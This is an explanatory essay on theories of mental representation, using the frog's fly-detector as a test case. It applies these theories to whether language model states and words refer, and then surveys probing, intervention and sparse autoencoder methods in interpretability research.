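Frogs snap at passing flies. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from nerve fibres that run from the frog's eye to its brain, and found some that fired strongly when a small dark object moved in front of the eye. They suggested that these fibres might be bug detectors. But frogs also snap at other small moving objects, including pellets. If the signal in these fibres is a representation, which some philosophers would dispute, it could be about flies, food or small dark moving things. Which of these it is about determines when it is wrong.

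| If the signal means | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | right | wrong | wrong |
| food | right | right | wrong |
| small dark moving thing | right | right | right |

The frog snaps in all three cases, so we can't find the correct row just by watching it. Philosophers have argued about this example for decades because it is simple enough to use as a test for every theory of content.

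### Causes and errors

According to the simplest theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so the signal would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would make no mistake when it snapped at a pellet. The same goes for a person who sees a horse in fog and takes it for a cow. If horses in fog are among the causes of her thought, the thought means "cow or horse in fog" and is true. The theory therefore leaves no room for misrepresentation. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

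It doesn't help to replace causes with statistical information. Suppose the signal fires 100 times in a week, 90 times at flies and 10 times at drifting seeds. Given the signal, the probability of a fly is 90%, and the probability of a fly or a seed is 100%. In general,

P(A or B | signal) ≥ P(A | signal)

so if content is whatever correlates best with the signal, "fly or seed" beats "fly", and "small dark moving thing" does just as well. There is also a problem about distance. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image causes the signal. As Landau and Keren point out, a causal theory does not explain why content should be fixed at one point along such a chain and not another. The image on the retina predicts the signal even better than the fly does.

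In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it. If anything else causes it later, that is an error. Fodor replied that a horse in fog would also have caused a learner's "cow" state during the lessons if one had come along, so the state carried the information "cow or horse in fog" from the start. The proposal also can't explain what the frog's state is about, because the frog's response to small moving things is largely inborn.

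Another option is to count only what causes the state in good conditions. This works for the horse, because the fog explains the mistake, but not for the frog, which will snap at a pellet in perfect light from a few centimetres away. We could stipulate that conditions are good only when no pellets are around, but that would already assume that the signal is about flies or food.

Fodor's own solution, from the late 1980s, was that a state is about the thing whose causal link to it does not depend on the links from other things. Horses in fog cause thoughts of cows only because cows do, so if cows stopped causing such thoughts, horses in fog would stop too. But if the thinker got better eyesight and no longer confused horses with cows, cows would still make her think of cows. The link from horses depends on the link from cows, but not the other way round, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence.

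In the frog, neither link depends on the other in this way. An eye that could reject pellets would still respond to flies, and one that could reject flies might still respond to pellets. Both links depend on the eye's response to small dark moving things, so by Fodor's test the signal is about those things, and he accepted this result. Critics have worried more about why the dependence holds in people. The natural explanation is that the thinker means to apply "cow" only to cows and would correct herself if she noticed the horse. But this relies on the notion of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain.

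### Functions and their history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. On a widely held view, this makes pumping the heart's function, which a stopped heart fails to perform. Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation in the same way. On these theories, a state can be wrong because it has a function that it sometimes fails to perform, and its function depends on what similar states did in the past.

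Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theory of this kind in the 1980s, starts from the parts of the animal that use the signal. When the signal fires, the frog's tongue shoots out and its stomach digests what it catches. This helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Her theory does not require the signal to be right most of the time, which is an advantage over theories based on correlation. For example, a beaver slaps its tail to warn others of danger, and the slap can mean danger even if nearly all slaps are false alarms, as long as the few true ones explain why beavers still do it.

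Karen Neander thought Millikan was wrong to start with how a representation is used. She argued that a sensory state is about what the sensory system has the function of responding to, and drew her evidence from the science of vision. Toads will hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignore the same strip when it moves sideways. Scientists explain this by the shape and motion that the toad's visual system detects, not by nutrition. Similarly, a frog that snaps at a pellet shows no sign of damaged eyes. So for Neander, the frog's visual signal is about something small, dark and moving, and it is correct when the frog sees the pellet. It would be wrong if a damaged eye made it fire at a large, still leaf.

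Fodor thought this disagreement showed a flaw in the whole approach. In the frog's ancestral ponds, small dark moving things were mostly food. Evolution favoured frogs that snapped at them, and this is true whether we describe the frogs as snapping at food or at small dark things. A defender can answer that the two properties played different roles, since being small and dark triggered the snap and being nutritious made it worthwhile. This is true, but it doesn't settle which property the frog's representation is about, which is where Neander and Millikan disagree.

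In 1992 Paul Pietroski described an imaginary case that makes Millikan's answer look strange. Creatures called kimus acquire a liking for red through a mutation, and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the trait spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill is about the absence of predators, although no kimu could recognise a predator. Millikan can accept this consequence, but it means that the content of an animal's internal states is a poor guide to what the animal can tell apart.

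In Dretske's later work, which combines information with function, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets that function when evolution or learning connects it to behaviour because of what it indicates. He also suggested how a state could represent the fly rather than a later link in the chain from fly to retina. If an animal recognised flies by their look, their buzz and any new sign it learned, its inner state would have many different immediate causes, with only the fly in common.

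In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself, now usually called Swampman. The duplicate walks and talks as Davidson did. But according to theories that base content on history, none of its inner states are about anything, because it has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. Likewise, a frog that lightning had just produced would snap at flies without representing them. Davidson accepted that his duplicate had no thoughts. Many readers find this hard to believe, since the duplicate would answer questions as sensibly as he did.

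Millikan and others reply that a theory of what representation is in real animals need not match our intuitions about impossible ones. We would call a liquid "water" if it looked and tasted like water, but would change our minds if analysis showed it was something else. The reply is reasonable, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants content to explain behaviour, because the frog and its duplicate do exactly the same things for the same physical reasons.

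### Shared structure

A map represents a town partly because the distances on the paper match the distances between the buildings. Some philosophers think inner states get their content in a similar way. The frog's brain contains something like a map, since neighbouring neurons in the area that receives signals from the eye respond to prey in neighbouring directions. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry cut frogs' optic nerves and turned their eyes upside down. When the nerves had grown back, the frogs struck downwards at prey above them and never learned to correct the error. It is natural to say that their brains misrepresented where the prey was.

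The standard objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. Four neurons in a row can be paired with four directions, ordered from left to right, in 4! = 24 ways. Only two of these pairings keep neighbours next to neighbours, the one that runs left to right and its reverse. But if we may use any relation between the directions, however artificial, we can define one for each of the 24 pairings that mirrors the order of the neurons. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If any relation will do, the claim that the world has a certain structure means little more than that it contains enough things.

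Insisting on natural relations, such as being next to each other in space, doesn't settle what the row of neurons represents, because the row also matches four brothers in order of age and four successive Tuesdays. We can rule out the brothers because the frog's tongue goes where the active neuron directs it, and whether it catches anything depends on where the prey is. So the match matters only if the animal uses it. Even then, the match fixes only where the thing is and doesn't help us decide whether it is a fly, food or something small and dark.

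### Roles in thought

According to conceptual-role theories, what a state represents depends on its connections with other states. Someone who has the concept "and" can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and can combine two beliefs into one. Plausibly, the meaning of "and" consists only of this role. A biologist's concept of a fly likewise connects with "insect", "wings" and "lays eggs", while her concept of food has quite different connections. The frog's signal leads to little besides a turn and a snap, so it has too few connections to distinguish "fly" from "food". A defender can reply that the signal has no content as precise as either English word, and this may well be right.

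Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example is a serious problem for the view that concepts of things in the world get their content from their role in inference. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences from "water", but people on Earth were talking about H₂O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ. The same role can therefore go with different contents. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses the example to introduce the view that reference depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) concludes that roles can fix the meanings of logical words and few others. Some philosophers, such as Block, combine a role inside the head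 with a separate account of reference.

Another difficulty is that people differ in almost everything they would infer. If every inference counts, a child and a biologist have different concepts of a fly and cannot disagree about flies. If only some count, the theory needs a principled way to choose them, and nobody has found one.

### Shea's account

In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea combined several of these ideas, starting with what a system achieves. A frog gets food into its stomach robustly, in bright and dim light and from different distances and directions. This outcome has also been stabilised, which means that past successes help explain why the frog still behaves this way. Evolution can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback, or the fact that an animal which eats stays alive to eat again. Shea calls a robust, stabilised outcome a task function.

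He then asks which relations between inner states and the world the system uses to perform that function. These can be correlations, such as the one between the frog's signal and its prey, or structural correspondences, such as the one between the map in its brain and directions around it. The relation that most directly explains the system's success determines the content. This makes the objection that correspondences are easy to find much weaker, because the match between the neurons and the four brothers doesn't help explain how frogs catch flies.

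The frog's signal correlates with small dark moving things and with food. Snapping at small dark moving things helps to feed the frog only because such things are usually edible. In a pond full of moving pellets, the signal would still correlate with small dark moving things, but the frog would starve. The correlation with food explains the frog's success more directly, so Shea's account favours "food", or something close to it, and treats the signal as an error when a pellet triggers it. That error also explains why the frog goes hungry. Neander could reply that the signal correlates with food only because the eye responds to small dark moving things, so her description explains more directly how the eye works. Shea prefers "food" because he starts from what the whole animal achieves. He also accepts that the content of such simple states may not be fully determinate, and perhaps no fact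 decides between "food" and "fly" in a pond where frogs eat only flies.

Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. As Landau and Keren explain, the states acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Similarly, once the new frog has caught some flies and survived because of them, its past successes explain its behaviour, and its signal is about food. Shea's account does not require millions of years of evolution, which makes the initial lack of settled content much easier to accept. It is still odd that the frog's signal should differ in content between the first snap and the hundredth when the same mechanism produces both.

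### A language model's state for "Paris"

Williams and colleagues ask whether a vector or direction in a neural network gets its content from its relation to inputs, to outputs or to something else. Suppose a researcher finds a state in a language model that occurs when a text mentions "Paris", "the French capital" or "the city with the Eiffel Tower". The state isn't specific to the word "Paris", but it could be about either the city or only a group of expressions that people use in similar contexts. These two candidates are like the fly and the image on the frog's retina, because the city has affected the model only through text.

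The causal theories favour the view that the state represents the expressions rather than the city. Each occurrence of the state results from some piece of text, and the city is much further back in the causal chain. Fodor's test gives the same result, because the state's link to the city depends on its link to the expressions, and not the reverse. If people renamed the city tomorrow, the trained model would still respond to the old expressions, but if it stopped responding to the expressions, it would have no link to the city. Someone could object that nobody would have written the texts without the city, but Fodor wanted the dependence to hold when the state occurs, not only in its history.

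Shared structure does not settle the question either. Researchers have recovered rough maps of where cities are from the activations of language models. But writers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, so the activations could match the statistics of the text as well as they match the geography of France. Dretske's suggestion about many routes is a little more encouraging. If a model also takes images as input, and the same state occurs for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a street plan of Paris and a sentence about the Seine, Paris is the simplest thing those inputs have in common.

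Conceptual role gives the answer most favourable to language models. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that these models capture important aspects of meaning because meaning comes from how internal states relate to one another. They concluded that finding out whether a model has such meaning requires examining its states, not just its training data or objective. If the model's state for "Paris" leads to those for "France", "capital" and "Seine" much as a person's does, it has much the same conceptual role. This defence assumes that a state can have meaning without a connection to the thing it is about, which is plausible for "and" and perhaps for "justice". But it leaves open which city the "Paris" state is about, because a duplicate model on a Twin Earth with a duplicate France would have the same states with the same roles.

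### The vector grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised this question about older AI programs in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call its modern form the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors rather than symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", and the table applies each one to the state for "Paris".

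| Kind of grounding | What it connects the state to |
|---|---|
| referential | the city |
| sensorimotor | stored sights and sounds of the city |
| relational | other states, such as those for "France" and "capital" |
| communicative | an understanding between speakers about which Paris they mean |
| epistemic | an entry in a store of facts |

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four connect the state to further representations, which leaves unexplained how those are about the city. This is true even of sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad had proposed as the solution, because a stored picture of the Eiffel Tower is also a representation. Giving a model a camera is therefore not enough, since its states might be about only patterns of pixels.

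*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, published version) sets two conditions for referential grounding, both drawn from teleosemantics. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. On the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. People wrote the training text in response to a world they could see and act in, so the text carries information about that world. The model gets this information indirectly, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from instruments and books.

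The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model's first training rewards it for predicting text. Suppose most web pages put a certain Paris museum on the wrong side of the Seine. A model that repeats the mistake has predicted the text well, just as a frog's signal is right about a pellet if it means only "small dark moving thing". On Shea's account too, this training stabilises success with text. So the main argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies on fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for being helpful, harmless and accurate. Whether an answer about the museum is accurate depends on where the museum is. If a state survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers about Paris, it has the function of carrying information about Paris.

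Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that learning to predict may sometimes be enough to make a model's internal states about a particular thing. A model that predicts moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces, because the position determines which moves are legal. This is more convincing for games than for cities, because predicting a move correctly means predicting a legal one, whereas people write many false things about Paris, and a model can predict those correctly too.

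### Whether training confers functions

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but denies that models have it. Cojocariu argues that training selects models for producing adequate language, and that they get their connection to the world from the people who rate their answers. Suppose raters approve 100 of a model's answers about Paris, 90 that are true and 10 that are false but convincing. Training strengthens the states behind all 100. The raters' approval directly explains this, so by the test under which the frog's state is about food, the model's states may be about what raters will accept.

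The objection is strong where raters judge by tone and plausibility. It is weaker where they look up the answer, because their approval then depends on the city itself, and we can't explain why the model came to say "Seine" and not "Loire" without mentioning where the river is. It is weaker still where feedback does not come from a person's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots whose training connects images, language and movement, so a state survives because it helps the robot bring about some result in the world. A robot that gets a cup's position wrong fails to pick it up, whatever anyone thinks of its attempt. So there may be no single answer for all of a model's states, and the history of a state matters more than whether the model has a body.

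Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, raised a different objection. Engineers also tune industrial controllers, which keep a temperature or a speed steady, until the controllers' inner states guide them successfully. People judge what counts as success in both cases, so why should the language model's states be about anything if the controller's are not? One could reply that the controller's states have a little content too. It also can't matter very much that people do the judging, because shepherds have bred sheepdogs for centuries by keeping the ones that herded well, and we still take a sheepdog's perceptions to be about sheep.

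A theory that relies on training history also faces the Swampman problem. If a random number generator happened to print exactly the weights of a trained model, the resulting model would answer every question about Paris in the same way. But it would have no history of selection, so on this theory its states would be about nothing until feedback had begun to stabilise its successes. The states of an ordinary copy would count as being about something, because its weights came from training, even though the activations of the two models would be indistinguishable.

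Even if training gives a model's internal states functions, their content may not be what an English speaker would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. A state that seems to represent Paris might cover a range of cases that matches no human concept.

### Words with a history

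Mandelkern and Linzen defend a different claim, that the words a model produces can refer, and their argument needs no premise about training. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, where it would mean nothing. Or Luke, a logic student, might text it to someone after reading one mistaken article. Luke has then said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantive belief about him is actually true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

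Ordinary speakers rely on others in the same way for "elm" and "beech". Many cannot tell the trees apart, but someone who points at an elm and says "this is a beech" is still mistaken, because her word means what experts use it to mean. If people can refer to things they have not experienced, a language model's lack of experience does not show that its words fail to refer. The names in its training text are more than bare shapes because each has a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers. They think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of its belonging, but do not claim to have settled the matter.

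Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about words and does not automatically extend to inner states. A photocopy of a guidebook refers to Paris, although nothing inside the photocopier represents the city. Someone could accept everything they say about a model's output and still think that its internal state for "Paris" is only about expressions.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership of the linguistic community too easy, because Putnam expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do, and it is controversial whether models can have such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, centre their argument on intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Most people would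 judge that what she said is false, although the same words would have been true if she had meant the cricket kind. So her intention decides what her words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any sound or mark could have meant something else and people need intentions to fix which conventions they are following.

If models have no such intentions, nothing makes a model's sentence "Paris is lovely in spring" about the city in France rather than the one in Texas. Deferring to other speakers would not help if deferring also requires an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such sentences.

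They deny that models have the necessary intentions, partly on the grounds that models trained on text have no information about the things words refer to. This seems too strong, because a text about Paris carries information about Paris, and many current models also learn from pictures. A better reason would be that a model has no stable aim of conveying anything to anyone. But a model that goes on to mention the Seine has presumably taken "Paris" in one way and not the other, and the state that led it to do so plays part of the role that Sita's intention plays. Whether that is enough to make the state an intention depends on what an intention is.

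The argument about intentions is also weaker against inner states than against words. The frog intends nothing by its signal. And an intention is itself a state with content, so if every such state needed an intention behind it, each intention would need another, without end. Someone could therefore deny that a model's sentences mean anything and still accept that its state for "Paris" is about Paris.

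Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two sets of claims. For a person in a situation *h*, P_human(h) contains the claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) contains the claims that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

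P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and otherwise contains what engineers call a hallucination. If the sources support "Paris is on the Seine" and the model's answer is "Paris is on the Loire", the answer falls outside the human set. The test compares the answer with human sources and not with the world. When the reliable sources all share an error, a model that repeats it has not hallucinated, and when a model makes a lucky guess that no source supports, it has.

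Floridi and colleagues describe people as directly connected to the world through experience, and models as lacking this connection. They conclude that any meaning in a model's output derives from human experience. But in their scheme a human reader always turns the output into claims about the world, so the framework assumes that the model's own states contribute no content. Their conclusion requires the premise that grounding needs unmediated access to the world. A person who has never been to Paris can think about the city without such access to it. Floridi and colleagues can reply that she has seen other cities, so her thoughts about Paris can build on that experience. This is a real difference between her and a model trained only on text, but it is not obvious why having seen Lyon should make her thoughts be about Paris.

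## Reading concepts from a neural network's activations

Researchers must find a model's state for "Paris" among thousands of numbers before they can ask whether that state is about the city. They usually begin with a concept they already have. They train a probe to detect it in the activations, change the activations along the direction the probe finds, and observe the effect on the network's output. Any of these steps can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

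### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network trained on photographs represents dogs. She runs a few thousand pictures through it, labels each one "dog" or "not a dog", and records the activation *h* of one layer for each picture. Her choice of pictures limits what she can find out, because a probe trained on these activations will learn whatever separates the dog pictures from the others.

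The usual probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and adds an offset *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for dogs and low for everything else. Suppose a layer has two units, and training produces *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −3. A picture of a dog that produces the activation (3, 1) gives a total of 4 and a probability of 98%. A picture of a lorry that produces the activation (0, 1) gives a total of −2 and a probability of 12%.

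The researcher then tests the probe on pictures that she left out of its training. If it does well, some weighted sum of the layer's units separates dogs from other things in pictures like hers. Success is more informative with a simple probe than with a powerful one, because a large enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from the raw pixels, without the network's processing.

### Random labels as a control

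Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they also trained probes on random labels, giving each word in the vocabulary one part of speech that it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

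| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise most of the random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

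Random labels also complicate comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise their labels. Low selectivity can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a new kind of probe scored 74% on random labels. That score made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

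### A "dog" probe that detects grass

People often photograph dogs outdoors. Suppose 90% of the researcher's dog pictures show grass, compared with 10% of her other pictures, and her probe has learned to detect only grass. She tests it on 100 new pictures of dogs and 100 of other things.

| Test pictures | Dogs on grass | Other things without grass | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
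| Grass in half of each group | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The probe scores 90% on the first set. On the second, where grass and dogs are unrelated, it does no better than chance. Testing on new pictures did not expose the problem because those pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

Comparing the grass probe with one trained on random labels would not expose the problem either. The random-label probe would get about half the new pictures right, so the grass probe would still have a high selectivity of 40 points. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the intended property. This is too strong, since high selectivity rules out memorisation but not the possibility that the probe is detecting a correlated property.

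A researcher who suspects that a dog probe is detecting grass can look only at the pictures with grass and check whether the probe still gives dogs higher probabilities than other things. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position.

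Each probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 by chance. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a model from the Llama family and 0.26 for one from the Qwen family, so the probes detected more than position. Such a control addresses only a confound that researchers have already identified.

### Changing the activation

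Even a probe that really detects dogs may pick up information that the network never uses. The researcher can test this by taking the activation for the lorry and moving it along the probe's weights:

h′ = h + α·w

With α = 1, the activation (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), and the probe's probability of a dog rises from 12% to 95%. Moving an activation along the probe's weights always raises the probe's output, so this rise is not evidence of anything. The researcher has to check whether the network's own answer changes from "lorry" to "dog".

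If the answer changes, the direction affects it. She should also try pushes of the same length in random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a network. A large push may also produce an activation that never occurs in normal processing, and the response may not show how the network handles ordinary pictures. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not use this direction, or later layers may make up for the push, as monkeys' brains did when experimenters inactivated an area involved in their decisions.

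Intervention does not fully solve the grass problem, because the network may have learned that things on grass are usually dogs. Adding more of the grass direction would then make it answer "dog" more often, although the direction encodes grass. The researcher can check whether "cow" and "lawn" also become more likely, as they should if the direction is about grass. So a successful intervention shows that a state affects the output, but the state could still be about several different things, as in the disjunction problem.

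### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these considerations into three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and gave a test for each. The pattern should carry information about the property, the network should use this information for its task, and it should be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

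The test for information is a successful probe. The information that activations carry about a property *Z* is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once one knows the activation. A probe's average loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the true labels, is never less than the remaining uncertainty. A low loss therefore guarantees a certain amount of information. On a balanced set of pictures, the uncertainty about "dog" is 1 bit. If the grass probe gives a probability of 90% with grass and 10% without, its average loss is about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about dogs. They really do carry it in these pictures, because grass is a good sign of dogs there. Harding defines information relative to a set of inputs, so the result does not extend to pictures where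 grass and dogs are unrelated.

To test whether a network uses an activation's information about a property, Harding would make the activation less informative about that property, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is continuing "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing this information should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, that change doesn't suggest it had used the number of the subject.

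The test for misrepresentation starts from a model's mistake. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, this supports her explanation.

It is difficult to erase a property from a network's activations without changing anything else. Harding examines a method that attempts the erasure, called iterative null space projection. It trains a linear probe to detect the property, removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until linear probes fail. If the network then does worse, it may be because it had used the property, or because the method also removed something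 else.

But erasing the direction for one property can also remove information about another. If the direction for dogs in a layer with two units is (1, 0) and the direction for grass is (0.8, 0.6), an activation of (2, 1) has a value of 2 for dogs and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 for grass. Erasing the dog direction leaves (0, 1), which reduces the value for dogs to 0 and the value for grass to 0.6. If the network can no longer recognise the dog, the experiment cannot show whether it needed the information about dogs or the information about grass. The value for grass would stay the same only if the two directions were perpendicular, and a network that encodes more properties than a layer has units cannot keep all their directions perpendicular. The method also misses information that only a non-linear probe can find.

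Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and searching for a change that affects the probe for dogs while barely affecting the others. Researchers can also use inputs that have one property without the other, such as dogs on carpets. If two properties always occurred together in training and no intervention can separate them, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. Shea said much the same about the frog's signal in a pond where frogs eat only flies.

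*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops her third condition, arguing that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation does not by itself explain anything. It also objects to making representation relative to a task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for beliefs. The test behind the condition is still worth keeping, because an explanation of a model's mistakes is much more convincing if correcting the supposed error in the activation also corrects the output.

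### Looking for concepts without a list

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, need no labels. They are small networks that try to rebuild each activation from a long dictionary of directions, called features, while using as few of them as possible:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the *d*'s are the directions and the *f*'s are their strengths, most of which are zero for any one input. People then look at the inputs that make a feature strong and guess what it stands for. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

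The features a researcher finds depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one might have separate features for terriers and spaniels. This is called feature splitting. As a simple example of how it can arise, suppose terriers produce the activation (3, 1) and spaniels (3, −1). The autoencoder is trained to minimise a loss, which in this example is the squared error in rebuilding the activation plus a tenth of the total strength of the features it uses.

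| Features in the dictionary | Strengths for a terrier | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | dog 3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| "terrier" and "spaniel" | terrier 3.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "dog" and two for what is peculiar to each breed | dog 3, peculiar to terriers 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

A dictionary with room for only one feature contains "dog". With more room, the solution with the fewest active features has a separate feature for each of the two breeds and none for dogs in general. This would be true even if the network itself first recognised a dog and then its breed. The preference for few active features is an inductive bias that can leave the dictionary without a concept that the network uses.

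Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules without asking which division is correct. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* similarly argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats.

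This answer works well for "dog" and "terrier", which can both be right because they describe an animal at different levels of detail. It works less well for disagreements at the same level of detail. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the model Llama 3 8B, starting from different random numbers. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were common to different runs. The runs had the same purpose, so purpose cannot explain why their features differed.

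Autoencoders have also been less useful than many researchers had hoped. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets, and found that the autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. Autoencoders may still be valuable for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of, which researchers can then test in other ways.

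### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A network trained on human text or on pictures labelled by people might contain human concepts only because people put them into the data. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in the program's network.

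They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one concept equals 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose designers had written formulas for features such as king safety. This definition is much less demanding than the one psychologists use, but it let them compute a concept's correct value for any position.

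The researchers drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games. For each concept, they trained linear probes on as many as 100,000 positions, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. As controls, they trained one probe to predict random numbers, which tests for memorisation, and another to predict the concept from the raw description of the board. If a probe predicts the concept better from a later layer than from the board, the network must have put the information into a more usable format.

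Probes predicted many concepts better from the inner layers than from the board, although rarely perfectly. Many concepts appeared at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast, and a second training run developed in much the same way. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's assessment of a position from human concepts. The number and value of the pieces mattered most early in training, while king safety and piece mobility became important only later.

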